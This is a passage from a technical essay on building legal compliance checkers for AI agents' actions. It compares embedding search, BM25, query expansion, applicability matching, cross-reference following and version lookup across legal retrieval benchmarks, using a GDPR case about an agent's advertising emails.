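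The searches mostly failed on Bar Exam QA. The embedder E5-large-v2 had a recall@10 of 7.0% and BM25 had 5.0%, compared with 68.7% and 40.4% on Natural Questions. E5-large-v2 did much worse on the past exams (0.9%) than on the preparation book (10.0%), possibly because the book's answer-key explanations can discuss the same dispute as the question, which makes them easier to match. If so, the lower figure is closer to what happens in real research, where nobody has written a passage about the case yet.

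On Housing Statute QA, E5-large-v2 found at least one correct provision in its first ten results for 50.6% of questions, but found all the correct provisions for only 24.4%. The best embedder tested, E5-mistral-7b-instruct, got 65.3% and 35.8%. The second measure is a little too strict, because some of the provisions listed as correct stopped being relevant when the researchers split broad questions into yes-or-no ones. But a checker generally needs every relevant provision, including those on scope.

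The papers that introduced the E5 models date from 2022 and 2023, and the study's language models were GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and GPT-4o-mini, so a current system would very likely find more. The comparison between benchmarks should remain more reliable than the absolute figures, because the same embedder did well on ordinary questions and very badly on legal ones.

### Spelling out the law before searching

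Lawyers translate a client's story into legal terms before searching for the law that applies. Su and colleagues describe how their annotators did this with a question about what to do after being bitten by someone's pet. They first put it into the terms of the Chinese civil code, "causing damage to other" and "domestic animals", and then looked for the articles. A language model can do this translation too. Researchers call this query expansion when the new text is added to the query, and query rewriting when it replaces the query.

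Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to identify the legal issue in each question and write out the rule that probably governs it, then added this text to the query. This raised the recall@10 of E5-large-v2 on Bar Exam QA from 7.0% to 15.9%. Asking the model to think step by step and answer the question raised recall less, to 12.8%, and asking it to paraphrase the question lowered recall slightly, to 6.1%.

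A generated rule can help retrieval even if it is wrong. One question concerns a newspaper that printed true but private facts about a woman's birth. GPT-3.5 generated a rule that correctly identified the issue as "public disclosure of private facts" but suggested that truth could be a defence, which the correct passage rules out. The generated text resembled that passage more than the question did, because it used the same legal vocabulary. A checker should therefore use such text only to search, and delete it before judging the conduct.

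The technique has since had mixed results, as this table shows. All figures are percentages, and the embedder differs between studies.

| Test and measure | BM25, before and after | Embedder, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Bar Exam QA, recall@10 | 5.0 → 11.3 | 7.0 → 15.9 |
| Housing Statute QA, at least one correct provision in ten | 40.8 → 51.1 | 50.6 → 52.7 |
| GreekBarRetrieval, recall@100 | 36 → 60 | 67 → 73 |
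| Saudi evidence articles searched separately, recall@10 | 8.8 → 70.7 | 19.6 → 67.4 |
| Polish exam questions, correct article ranked first | 61.7 → 50.4 | 52.3 → 50.0 |

The large Saudi gain comes from a method in which a language model divides the facts into one to five disputed issues and, for each, writes a likely rule, some legal keywords and a guess at the chapter. The program searches with all of these and merges the results. This recovered most of the evidence articles that a single embedding had missed, but it barely changed embedders' recall on the family articles, which they had already found fairly well. Shibli and colleagues didn't test which part of the method produced the gain, and they point out that the model may have partly relied on memorized statutes. If it did, the method would work less well for obscure or recent laws, which are the ones a checker most needs to look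 up.

*Annotated Surrogate Retrieval for Polish Statutory Law* (Cengiz, 2026), the source of the Polish results, tested searches of 82,508 articles with questions from the entrance exams for legal traineeships. These questions name the statute and closely follow its wording, so rewriting them replaces good search terms with worse ones. A description of an AI system's behavior is more like the Greek or Saudi facts, written in ordinary language with irrelevant details mixed in, so rewriting it would probably help a checker.

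Beta and colleagues also tried ten rounds of searching. In each round, a language model wrote a keyword query, BM25 returned 100 articles, and the model kept the useful ones and used them to plan the next query. This raised BM25's recall@10 from 16% to 52%, slightly above the best embedder's 48%. Its recall@100 was only 67%, partly because the model discarded some correct articles. Each query took nearly 27 minutes on their desktop computer, compared with about five seconds for a single rewrite followed by an embedding search. That is too slow to check every act of a busy agent, but might be reasonable for a serious incident.

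### Why better searches did not always give better answers

Zheng and colleagues had language models answer the questions using the retrieved passages, and the results were often disappointing. With BM25 on Housing Statute QA, query expansion raised the chance of finding a correct provision by ten percentage points, but when Llama 3 8B chose its most confident answer from ten passages, its accuracy went from 66.4% to 66.2%.

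Part of the explanation is arithmetic. A better search can only help on the questions where it newly finds the correct passage, and only as much as that passage helps the model:

gain in accuracy ≈ gain in recall × (accuracy with the correct passage − accuracy with no passage)

On Bar Exam QA, Llama 3 8B answered 37.8% of questions correctly with no passage and 57.4% with the correct passage. Expansion raised the recall@10 of E5-large-v2 by 8.9 points, so we should expect accuracy to rise by about 0.089 × 19.6, or 1.7 points. It actually rose by 2.9 points, possibly because American courts state the same rule in many decisions, so a passage that the answer key doesn't count as correct can be just as useful.

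How much retrieval helped GPT-4o-mini depended on the task. On the bar exam questions, retrieved passages raised its accuracy from 49.7% to 50.2%, and even with the correct passage it reached only 62.8%. On the housing questions, retrieved provisions raised its accuracy from 48.2% to 71.7%, not far below the 78.0% it reached with the correct ones. A model can hardly guess whether eviction records are public in a particular state, but the answer is often plain once it has the provision. The bar exam questions were harder because the search seldom found the correct passage, and the model often failed to apply it to a complicated dispute even when the researchers supplied it.

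A model can also know the law so well that it hardly needs the search. In Cengiz's test, a small Gemini model answered 92.7% of the Polish multiple-choice questions correctly with nothing retrieved and 94.3% with the correct article in its prompt, so accuracy on such questions can't be used to tell a good search from a bad one.

Asking the model to name the article behind its answer was more revealing. It named the right one 47.0% of the time with nothing retrieved and 70.3% when given the correct article. When Cengiz supplied random articles from the correct statute instead, that fell to 37.7%. So a failed search can be worse than no search, especially when its results look plausible.

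### When word matching is still better

In the Polish study, BM25 ranked the correct article first for 61.7% of questions, compared with 52.3% for the embedder. This result depends on the choice of embedder as well as on how close the questions are to the statutes. Cengiz used multilingual-e5-large, which reached a recall@100 of 55% on the French questions in Lotfi and colleagues' study, where the best model reached 78%. A stronger embedder might well have reversed the Polish result. Similarly, on COLIEE's case-law task, BM25 had a higher recall@10 (38%) than E5-large-v2 (33%) but a lower one than the larger E5-mistral-7b-instruct (52%).

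BM25 also does well once a language model has put the query into legal terms. On the Saudi evidence articles, a version of BM25 that matches four-letter sequences reached a recall@10 of 75.2% with the rewritten queries, and the best embedder reached 75.0%. BM25 also runs without a graphics processor, matches article numbers and statute names exactly, and doesn't require processing the whole collection again when an embedding model is replaced.

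Running both searches and merging the lists has had mixed results. The usual method, reciprocal rank fusion, gives each provision 1/(60 + rank) points from each list and adds them up. In the Greek study, this lowered the recall@100 of Qwen3-8B from 67% to 64%. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which tested searches of Korean statutes, also found slight losses from fusion, but larger gains from following the links between articles. In the Polish study, fusion put the correct article in the first ten results for 80.3% of questions, compared with 76.1% for BM25 and 71.6% for the embedder. Merging seems to help when the two searches are about equally good, and otherwise to give worse results than the better search alone. A developer can test both searches on a few hundred labelled descriptions to see whether merging is likely to help.

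### Whether to train the embedder on law

"Legal training" can mean two things, and the evidence for them differs. One is training on pairs of questions and correct articles, as Louis and Spanakis did, which clearly works. In the bilingual study, FlauBERT, a French model with only 138 million parameters, was trained on the 886 Belgian questions and reached a recall@100 of 78.2%, slightly above the best commercial model.

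The other is to train on legal documents in general and hope that the model gets better at every legal search. Butler and colleagues note that the top three models on MLEB had all been optimised for law in some way. Voyage 3.5 ranked third there but only 23rd on a general leaderboard, which Gemini Embedding led. But these models differ in many other respects, and choosing a strong recent embedder seems to matter more than choosing a legal one. Qwen3 Embedding 8B, a general-purpose model, came fourth on MLEB, ahead of the specialised Voyage Law 2. On the Greek questions, the specialised Euler-Legal-V1 had almost the same recall@100 as Qwen3-8B (68% against 67%) and was well behind Gemini-001.

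The first kind of training would be the better investment for a checker, but it needs descriptions of agents' conduct that lawyers have paired with the right provisions. Louis and Spanakis estimated that a jurist paid €200 an hour takes about ten minutes to label a question. At that rate, a training set as large as theirs would cost about €30,000 for each body of law, and somebody would have to update it whenever the law changed.

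## Why the most similar provision may not apply

Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR are hard to tell apart by their wording. Both list what a controller must tell people whose data it processes. As adopted, Article 13 lists twelve items and Article 14 lists thirteen. Eleven of these appear in both articles in almost the same words, including the controller's identity, the purposes of the processing and the right to complain to a supervisory authority. The remaining item in Article 13 is whether people have to provide the data, and the remaining two in Article 14 are the categories of data and their source.

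Article 13 applies if the controller collected the data from the person, and Article 14 applies if it did not. The data for the Lyon emails came from a public directory, so Article 14 applies. But an embedding represents the whole description, and most of it (a company, names, addresses, an advertisement, missing information) fits both articles equally well. If the search returned only Article 13, the checker would look for a breach of the wrong duty and consider the wrong exceptions, since Article 13 has one exception and Article 14 has four, including one for cases where informing people would take disproportionate effort.

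A recent dispute in Stockholm depended on the same condition. A public transport company gave its ticket inspectors body cameras, and the Swedish privacy authority fined it, partly because it had told the filmed passengers too little. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release *GDPR* (2025), the company argued that Article 14 applied because it had collected the data indirectly. The court disagreed because filming people counts as collecting data from them, even if they do nothing and don't know about it. Collection is indirect when the controller has no direct contact with the person and gets the data from another source, as the Lyon company did.

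Criminal codes contain many such pairs of similar provisions. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) describes an Indian forgery case in which section 465 of the penal code applied and section 467 did not. Section 465 punishes forgery in general, while section 467 covers only the forgery of certain documents, such as wills. Court decisions can also look alike but differ on one decisive point. *Incorporating Legal Structure in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Ho, Colby and Fisher, 2025) gives the example of two copyright disputes over the unauthorised use of a film, which may end differently because one use was a parody.

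### Embeddings and the word "not"

Articles 13 and 14 differ mainly by a negation, and *NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023) tested how well search programs handle negations. It used pairs of short texts that were identical except for a negation, with one question for each text. A program got credit for a pair only if it ranked the right text first for both questions, so random guessing would score 25%. Most of the programs did no better than that.

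*Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof et al., 2025) repeated the test with newer models. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large scored 22.6%, and the best embedder, GritLM-7B, scored 39.0%. The language model o3-mini, which read the question and both texts together, scored 77.3%.

An embedder can score below chance by mostly ignoring the "not", even if it doesn't get negations backwards. It gives the two texts nearly the same embedding, so whichever text is slightly closer to the questions tends to rank first for both. When that happens, the embedder gets one question right and the other wrong, which earns no credit.

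Much of the gap between the embedders and o3-mini probably arises because an embedder processes every provision before seeing any behavior description, so it can't compare the provision's condition with the facts. A language model that gets both texts at once can check the description for the particular fact the condition mentions.

Training on such pairs helps only partly. Van den Elsen and colleagues raised an embedder's score to about 50% this way, but it became worse at ordinary searches. The training also didn't help on a different test, in which the negation was in the query. Such negations matter here too, because the Lyon description says that the emails did *not* name the company. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues, 2025) also notes that embedders do worse on such queries. None of these texts were statutes, and the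 embedders that lead the legal rankings today weren't tested, so the exact scores may be out of date.

### Selecting rules by their conditions

Sun and colleagues describe the general problem as a mismatch between what a search optimises and what the task needs. Similarity search returns the k passages closest to the input. The target is a different set:

target(x) = { r : cond(r) holds for x }

Here r is any rule in the document, x is the input, and cond(r) is the rule's condition. The size of this set depends on the facts, whereas someone has to choose k in advance. A rule's membership in the set also doesn't depend on how other rules score. In the invented ranking for the Lyon emails, Article 13 came first but didn't apply, so any k or minimum score that returned the five applicable provisions would also have returned Article 13.

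Their alternative is applicability matching, which means asking for each rule separately whether the facts satisfy its condition. It has three stages.

The first stage happens once, in advance. A language model copies out the passages that require, forbid, permit or recommend something, and splits them into rules with one condition and one action each. It then rewrites vague conditions so that someone could check them against an input, and compares related rules to find duplicates and conflicts. Finally, an ordinary program discards any rule whose source passage it can't find in the document. For example, Article 14 might produce a rule with the condition "the controller obtained a person's data from someone other than that person" and the action "tell the person where the data came from".

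In the second stage, a language model gets the input and one rule, and answers yes or no to whether the input satisfies the rule's condition. The general version of the method leaves the action out of the prompt because, Sun and colleagues argue, a model shown an attractive action tends to answer yes even when the condition doesn't hold. The model judges each rule in a separate prompt so that the rules can't interfere with one another.

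In the third stage, another prompt gives the model the task along with the actions of the matching rules and nothing else.

In a legal checker, the last stage would need the original text as well as the action, because the checker has to cite the provision and go through its elements. The model would also need "unknown" as a third answer for doubtful cases, because the second-stage prompt instructs it to answer no if the input doesn't clearly satisfy the condition. If the Lyon description left out the directory, the model would answer no for both Article 13 and Article 14, and the checker would conclude that the company had no duty to inform anybody, although one of the two must apply.

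Cutting a statute into small rules is also risky because an article may depend on the chapter it belongs to. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) argues that a similarity search can't guarantee that it will return the higher-level text with the fragment, so the program has to store the links between the two and follow them.

### Tests on Wikipedia, Python and basketball

Sun and colleagues tested the method on three sets of rules: Wikipedia's policy on neutral writing; PEP 8, the style guide for the Python programming language; and the agreement that governs contracts and trades in the NBA, the American basketball league. None of these is statutory law. The table shows the results when the model DeepSeek-V4 did both the matching and the task. For similarity search, it gives the best result from four settings, which supplied 5, 10, 15 or 20 passages.

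| Task | No rules supplied | Similarity search | Every rule supplied | Applicability matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased Wikipedia sentences fixed | 32.7% | 60.8% | 63.5% | 68.2% |
| Python style score (maximum 10) | 9.12 | 9.21 | 9.32 | 9.36 |
| Basketball problems solved | 42.9% | 43.6% | 39.7% | 44.2% |

The Wikipedia result is the most encouraging. The model rewrote 107 sentences that editors had reported as breaching the policy, and a language model judged whether each rewrite fixed the problem. Matching fixed about eight more sentences than the best similarity search and about five more than supplying every rule, while using only 21 rules on average. Two human raters, who didn't know which method had produced each rewrite, ranked the methods in the same order on 40 of the cases.

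In a further test on the same sentences, Sun and colleagues tried to find out whether the gain came from cutting the policy into rules or from asking about applicability. They used a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, to write the sentences, and tried all four combinations:

| What the program selects from | Selected by similarity | Selected by applicability |
|---|---|---|
| Passages of 500 characters | 53.3% | 59.8% |
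| Separate rules | 54.2% | 64.5% |

Changing the selection method made more difference than changing the text to select from, but the figures probably overstate the benefit of changing the method. The 53.3% comes from a similarity search that supplied 20 passages, the worst of the four settings for this model. With 15 passages, similarity search reached 58.9%, one sentence short of the 59.8% for applicability. In the bottom row, similarity search returned 21 rules and matching returned about 33. This model did well when it got more rules (62.6% with all of them), so part of the ten-point gain may come from the larger number.

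The test shows fairly clearly that cleaning up the text doesn't fix similarity search. Embedding separate rules with their conditions stated explicitly improved the result by only one sentence compared with embedding raw passages.

Another control kept the rules and the model-based selection but had the model select every rule that was relevant, meaning plausibly useful for handling the sentence, whether or not its condition held. The model selected about 34 rules instead of 22, and the share of sentences fixed fell from 68.2% to 63.6%, nearly the same as when every rule was supplied. This version also included each rule's action in the prompt, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from selecting by relevance and how much from including the action. A checker can easily avoid both problems by using only the rule's condition in the prompt and having the model judge whether it holds.

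The basketball problems are the most like law. The agreement is about 60,000 words long and has many exceptions that resemble one another. Each problem describes one or more transactions, and the model must determine whether they break the rules and, if so, name the offending transaction and the responsible team. Out of 156 problems, the model solved 69 with matching, 68 with the best similarity search and 67 with no rules. These differences are too small to show that any of the three works better than the others.

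The average combines two opposite results. On problems with a single transaction, matching solved 65.6%, compared with 55.7% for the best similarity search. On problems with two transactions, matching solved 36.2%, while a similarity search that supplied ten passages solved 46.4%. Sun and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the longer problems to combining several rules after finding them, which better selection can't fix. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why matching did worse than similarity search on those problems. Matching may have discarded rules that only became relevant once the model had worked out the effect of an earlier transaction. If so, a checker that matches provisions to a long sequence of acts could make the same mistake, so it should describe the situation again after each act that changes it.

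Sun and colleagues expect their method to help most when the inputs are concrete and the rules abstract, when each rule has a sharp condition, and when the document contains many similar-looking rules. Statutes usually apply many abstract, similar-looking rules to concrete facts, but many of their conditions are vague. Skipping the step that makes conditions checkable lowered the share of Wikipedia sentences fixed by 4.6 points. On the basketball problems, it lowered Qwen3-30B's score by 6.7 points and raised the average number of rules selected from 14 to 34. A program may sharpen a style guide's wording without much harm. But Article 14 requires controllers to inform people "within a reasonable period", and a language model that replaced this with a fixed number of days would be making up law.

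### Distractors in legal texts

A distractor is a provision that resembles the behavior description but doesn't apply to it. *LegalPincite* (Rampisela, Olsen and Colavizza, 2026) provides some direct evidence of how common such lookalikes are in legal texts, although the evidence comes from court decisions rather than statutes. The researchers collected paragraphs from judgments of the EU's Court of Justice that cite particular paragraphs of earlier judgments. They removed the citations and tested whether a search could find the cited paragraphs.

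For 69 of these queries, they measured how similar each of about 471,000 candidate paragraphs was to the query. Their measure was the longest sequence of words that the query and the candidate share in the same order, as a proportion of the query. For about 67% of the queries, the most similar paragraph was one that the court had not cited.

This figure needs careful interpretation. Most queries have only one or two cited paragraphs, which are ranked against hundreds of thousands of others, so an uncited paragraph should be expected to score higher at least sometimes. Nobody has checked all the uncited paragraphs, and some may state the same rule as the cited one. The measure also counts shared words, and an embedder might do better.

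The right text may still be near the top of the list when a strong distractor ranks first. In the same collection, BM25, the keyword formula, placed at least one cited paragraph in its first ten results for 78.5% of about 9,700 queries. So the search often finds the right paragraph along with some wrong ones, and something else has to separate them.

Adding a second program that also ranks by similarity or general relevance may not help identify the provision that applies. Rampisela and colleagues had three models reorder the first 50 results of a keyword search, and all three made the order worse. On a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards correct results near the top, the score fell from 0.625 to 0.583 with the best model and to 0.430 with the worst. The models were fairly small, had not been trained on this task, and were not asked whether a provision's conditions were met.

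*ALARB* tests the separation step with real statutes, using Saudi commercial cases. The researchers first tried to find the applicable articles by comparing the embedded facts of each case with all of the roughly 2,400 articles in eight statutes and their regulations. They called the results "extremely poor" and switched to multiple-choice questions with four articles each.

The 1,159 questions came in two versions. In the easier one, the three wrong articles were random picks from the same statute. In the harder one, they were the three articles whose embeddings were closest to the correct article's.

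| Model | Random articles from the same statute | Most similar articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.4% | 76.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86.7% | 77.3% |
| o4-mini | 90.1% | 73.6% |
| AceGPT-v2-8B | 81.8% | 52.7% |

GPT-4o's error rate rose from 9.6% to 23.2% on the harder version of the test. A checker that starts with an embedding search will face something like that version all the time, because the search returns articles that resemble one another. A developer who tests the selection step on random wrong answers will therefore underestimate its error rate.

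Some of the extra errors may be correct answers, because courts don't cite every article that applies, and a similar article is more likely than a random one to be an applicable article the court left out. The models are also more than a year old, and current ones would very likely score higher. However, the test was easier than a checker's task because the models knew that one of the four articles was correct, while a checker's list may contain several applicable provisions or none.

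### What it would cost to judge every provision

The simplest way to use applicability matching would be to skip the search and judge every provision against every act. The Belgian collection that Louis and Spanakis assembled has about 22,600 provisions. If a company's agents perform 10,000 actions, this comes to

22,600 × 10,000 = 226,000,000 judgments.

Suppose each prompt takes 500 tokens for the instructions, the description and the provision. Checking one action would then take 11.3 million tokens. At an assumed low price of $0.10 per million tokens, checking one action would cost $1.13 and checking all the actions $11,300. A company might pay $1.13 per action to investigate a serious incident, but probably not to check each email an agent sends. Splitting the provisions into separate rules would multiply the number of judgments again.

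Sun and colleagues acknowledge that judging every rule takes extra work, but this was manageable because their largest document had 195 rules. They also note that there is little need to select rules if all of a document's rules fit comfortably in the prompt.

Checking more provisions increases the number of mistakes as well as the cost. If the model wrongly marks just one provision in a thousand as applicable, each action will come with about 23 provisions that don't apply, and the later steps would have to examine and reject all of them.

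Some of the 226 million judgments are unnecessary. If the behavior description combines 4,000 deliveries into one mailing, the checker has one act to judge instead of 4,000. Many conditions also stay the same between acts. The Lyon company is established in the EU whatever its agent does, so the checker can settle that part of Article 3 once, when the company starts using the agent. It would have to check again if the agent began dealing with people in other countries, because their laws might also apply.

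A checker could also judge whole statutes before single provisions. The Belgian collection has 32 codes, averaging about 700 articles each. If the checker first judged whether each code could govern the act, and three codes remained, it would need 32 + 3 × 700 = 2,132 judgments, less than a tenth of the number needed to check every article. But wrongly ruling out a code would exclude all its provisions.

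### Searching first and matching second

The usual compromise is to let an embedding search pick, say, 100 candidates, and to ask about applicability only for those. The number of judgments falls from 226 million to one million. At the same assumed price, each action costs half a cent. The matching step can then remove distractors such as Article 13, but it can't restore anything the search has missed:

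share of applicable provisions kept = recall@k × share of the retrieved ones that the model accepts

The best embedder on the Greek bar exam questions had a recall@100 of 77%. If the matching model accepted 95% of the applicable provisions retrieved, the checker would end up with 73% of all applicable provisions.

The search drops the provisions that least resemble the description, which are the ones applicability matching helps with most. A rule that shares its vocabulary with the facts will usually be among the candidates anyway, as with the Python style guide, where matching gained little. The rules that need matching are abstract or about a side issue, and a search that runs first may remove them before the model can judge them. So the gains that Sun and colleagues measured on Wikipedia's policy, where the model judged every rule, may shrink considerably when a search comes first.

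How much they shrink depends on the number of candidates. Going from 100 to 1,000 would raise the assumed cost per action from half a cent to five cents, which may still be acceptable. Adding candidates does less harm here than adding passages does in ordinary retrieval-augmented generation, where every passage goes into the same prompt and can confuse the model. With matching, each candidate gets its own prompt, and only those that pass reach the final step. But each extra candidate is still another chance of a false match.

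A checker should include some provisions regardless of their similarity scores. Whenever it retrieves anything from a statute, it can automatically add that statute's articles on scope, so that retrieving Article 14 of the GDPR also brings in Articles 2 and 3. It can also use a list of pairs of similar provisions, such as Articles 13 and 14. If the search returns either one, the checker should judge both, and treat a finding that both or neither apply to the same piece of data as a sign of an error. Someone has to compile the list, but a program could propose pairs by looking for provisions with very similar embeddings, which is how *ALARB* found its harder wrong answers.

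A developer can measure what the search misses by occasionally skipping it and having the matching model judge every provision. Checking a random sample of 200 actions against all 22,600 provisions would take about 4.5 million judgments and cost $226 at the assumed price. Lawyers would then review the provisions that the model accepted but the search had left out. Some would be the model's mistakes, and the rest would show which parts of the law the search tends to miss.

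## Definitions, exceptions, amendments and jurisdiction

The Lyon company probably breached Article 14 of the GDPR, but the article's main rule is not enough to establish this. The rule sets out what "the controller" must tell people about their "personal data", and Article 4 defines both terms. Article 3 determines whether the regulation applies to the company, and the exceptions are in Article 14's fifth paragraph, well after the duty. None of these passages closely resembles a description of an agent that copied a directory and sent 4,000 advertisements.

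### What the verdict on the emails depends on

Article 4 defines personal data as any information about an identified or identifiable human being. A named person's work address counts, but a shared address for general enquiries usually doesn't. If a quarter of the directory entries were shared addresses, the company would not have to give anyone information about those entries. Neither this definition nor the definition of "controller" mentions email, directories or advertising.

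Article 3 has two main rules. Under the first, an establishment in the EU, such as the Lyon office, is enough for the law to apply, wherever the servers and recipients are. The second covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. If the company were in Toronto and had no European office, the second rule would matter, and the checker would need to know where each of the 4,000 recipients was.

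Paragraph 5 of Article 14 lifts the duty to inform people in four situations: they already have the information, informing them would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, a law expressly requires the company to obtain or disclose the data, or the data must stay confidential under a duty of professional secrecy. The company might well claim that informing 4,000 people would take disproportionate effort, but it was already writing to all of them and could have added two sentences to the advertisement with almost no extra work. The disproportionate-effort exception gives archives, scientific research and statistics as examples, so a search for advertising emails is less likely to find the exception than the duty.

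The number of provisions needed to answer a legal question can vary widely. *JuriFindIT* (Dalla Noce, Colla et al., 2026) is a benchmark of 895 questions about Italian and EU law, in which legal experts marked every article that helps to answer each question. At least 95% of the civil law questions need only one article, but half of the privacy questions need 15 or more, and one needs 113. If a question has 15 correct articles, a search that returns five can find at most a third of them.

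### Embedding an article with its place in the code

One remedy is to give the embedding model more than the article's own words. The Saudi study simply put the name of the law and the chapter before each article. Louis, van Dijck and Spanakis (2023) noticed that legal experts rely heavily on such headings to find articles, and built a more elaborate version in *Finding the Law*.

They represent the law as a tree, in which books contain titles, titles contain chapters, and so on down to the articles. A program embeds every heading and every article, and then recomputes each article's embedding from those of its neighbours in the tree:

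new(a) = f( Σⱼ αₐⱼ × W × old(j) )

Here old(j) is the current embedding of neighbour j, αₐⱼ is the weight the program gives to that neighbour, W is a grid of numbers the program learns in training, and f is a fixed function applied to the sum. The program applies this update three times, so information can travel three steps through the tree.

Dalla Noce and colleagues built a newer version that adds a link wherever one article cites another. They tested it on 179 of their own questions, and tested it without the citation links on the Belgian questions. All figures are percentages.

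| Test | Text only | With headings | With headings and citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian questions, recall@5 | 76.0 | 77.8 | 77.1 |
| Italian questions, recall@100 | 91.3 | 90.6 | 90.9 |
| Belgian questions, recall@100, 2023 version | 82.7 | 84.3 | – |
| Belgian questions, recall@100, 2026 version | 88.4 | 88.7 | – |

The headings moved some correct articles into the first five results, but a gain of 1.8 points on 179 questions is equivalent to finding every correct article for about three more questions. With 100 results, which a checker can handle, the Italian search did slightly worse with the extra structure. On the Belgian questions, switching from the older text-only model to the newer one added 5.7 points, far more than the headings added to either model.

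Citations may still help with a case like the Lyon emails. Nearly two-thirds of the Italian questions are about civil law and usually need only one article, so the average mostly reflects questions with no further articles to find. Only 69 of the 895 questions concern privacy. But headings probably can't solve the problem of similar provisions. Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR are in the same section, so mixing in their shared neighbours should make their embeddings more alike.

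### Following cross-references

A program can also run an ordinary search and then follow the citations in the results. *Beyond Case Law* tests this with SearchFireSafety, a benchmark with 876 questions that members of the public sent to South Korea's fire agency. In the country's fire safety law, an act states general principles, and decrees, rules and technical standards fill in the details.

One person asked whether an open corridor counts towards the floor area when officials decide whether a floor is "windowless". The fire safety decree defines a windowless floor, but for floor area it refers to a decree under the Building Act that explains how to measure a building. The search easily finds the fire safety decree, but the answer is in the other decree, which has no obvious connection with windowless floors.

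The method gives a bonus to each provision that the top search results cite:

new score = old score + β × bonus × (1 − old score)

The setting β controls how much citations count. A provision's citation bonus is larger if the provisions citing it scored well, and smaller if they cite many others or if the provision itself is widely cited. Provisions that the search ranked low gain the most. If β × bonus is 0.2, a score of 0.30 rises to 0.44, while a score of 0.90 rises to 0.92.

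With a small Qwen3 embedder, this raised recall@10 from 48.7% to 53.3% and recall@50 from 69.0% to 73.5%. With a better embedder, BGE-M3, recall@10 rose only from 53.8% to 54.7%, and recall@50 from 72.8% to 74.6%. Citations helped more here than in the Italian test, but switching from Qwen3 to BGE-M3 without citations improved recall@10 about as much as adding citations to Qwen3.

The method would do little for the Lyon emails. Article 14 cites the GDPR's articles on lawful grounds, sensitive data, automated decisions, transfers abroad and research, but not Article 3 or Article 4. Drafters rarely cite a definition each time they use the defined term. The method also discounts widely cited provisions to stop an Article 1 from turning up in every search, and this would count against a definitions article too. A checker should instead link defined terms to their definitions, and attach the definition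 whenever it retrieves a provision that contains the term.

A language model may not notice when a provision it needs is missing. *Beyond Case Law* includes 3,395 multiple-choice questions that can be answered only with two linked provisions. When models got both, they answered 79% to 86% correctly. The researchers then withheld the second provision and added an option saying the question couldn't be answered, which was now the correct choice. GPT-4o chose it 72% of the time, and four open models chose it 43% to 54% of the time. Further training on legal texts made two Qwen3 models better at answering with both provisions but worse at noticing that one was missing. Current models may well do better, but a developer should run this test before trusting a model to check legal compliance. A program can also catch some of these gaps by listing the citations and defined terms it failed to resolve.

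### Which version was in force

Amendments create a further problem, because successive versions of an article are often nearly identical. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* gives the example of Article 6 of Brazil's constitution, which lists social rights. An amendment added housing to the list in 2000. If somebody asks whether a right to housing existed in 1999, the current text matches the question better than the 1999 text because it mentions housing, even though it was not yet law in 1999.

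Repealed law can mislead a search in the same way. Article 11 of the EU's 1995 data protection directive dealt with informing people whose data the controller had not obtained from them. Article 14 of the GDPR now covers the same subject in much the same words. The GDPR repealed the directive in 2018, but the text of Article 11 contains no sign of the repeal.

What the checker needs is a lookup by date:

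version(p, t) = the text v of provision p for which start(v) ≤ t < end(v)

Here t is the date of the act rather than the date of the check. The start is the day the text began to apply. Filling in these dates takes work because an amending law usually contains only the changes, so someone has to assemble the full text for each period.

*Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* argues that a legal search program should always look up which version of a provision was in force and which official acts made it so, and never leave a language model to infer this from the text. A provision's validity depends on acts such as enactment, amendment and repeal, which are recorded outside its wording. The program should also record binding court decisions, since they can change the law while the text stays the same. Brazil's constitutional clause on the presumption of innocence has had the same wording since 1988,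 but the courts changed their position in 2009, 2016 and 2019 on whether it allows imprisonment before the final appeal.

The paper supports this with legal theory and examples, and states that it doesn't report a benchmarked comparison of existing systems. *Beyond Case Law* doesn't include one either. Its researchers noticed that commercial search engines often put fire codes from before a 2022 reform at the top of their results, and avoided the problem by collecting only rules in force on 30 April 2025. Neither paper measures how often a search returns the wrong version of a rule, or how much a full record of legal events would help.

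I doubt that the central claim needs an experiment, though.

If an official database records when a repeal took effect, looking up the date is more reliable than guessing it from the wording. But a benchmark on American unemployment law suggests that the lookup isn't enough.

### Unemployment law in fifty states

Lawyers at the US Department of Labor regularly compare the states' unemployment insurance laws. Each comparison takes about six months and fills 200 pages of tables. In *AI for Statutory Simplification*, Hariri and Ho (2025) used these tables to build a benchmark called LaborBench. One of its questions is whether a claimant in a given state can have state income tax withheld from their benefits.

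*Benchmarking Legal RAG* used 1,647 of the yes-or-no questions to test two commercial products and STARA, a research tool that some of the same researchers helped build. STARA splits a state's code into provisions and attaches to each one the definitions, cross-references and higher-level text it depends on. A keyword filter removes most provisions, and a language model then judges each of the rest separately. This method resembles applicability matching more than similarity search.

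| System | Accuracy | Share of its yes answers that were right | Share of true yeses it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering yes | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Best standard RAG | 66% | 57% | 81% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA, official answers | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| STARA, corrected answers | 92% | 94% | 89% |

The correction covers the 181 times STARA answered yes where the official answer was no. In 135 of these, STARA was right and the Department's lawyers had missed a provision. They most often missed waivers, which are exceptions to the duty to repay benefits that the state paid by mistake. For California, the official tables list only a waiver for financial hardship, while the code also has one for people who were not at fault and another for overpayments that the employer induced.

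The 92% isn't comparable with the commercial scores, because the researchers didn't fully recheck those tools' answers. Rechecking them would be unlikely to close the gap. If Westlaw AI had found all 135 missing provisions, its accuracy would have risen by about eight points, to 66%. In a sample of 47 of its apparent false alarms, only five were correct. Many of the others relied on provisions about a related subject, such as deductions for child support when the question was about food stamps. Westlaw AI also accepted only 300 characters of input, so the researchers had to shorten the background to each question. STARA's figure may be a little high, because nobody systematically rechecked cases where both STARA and the Department answered no.

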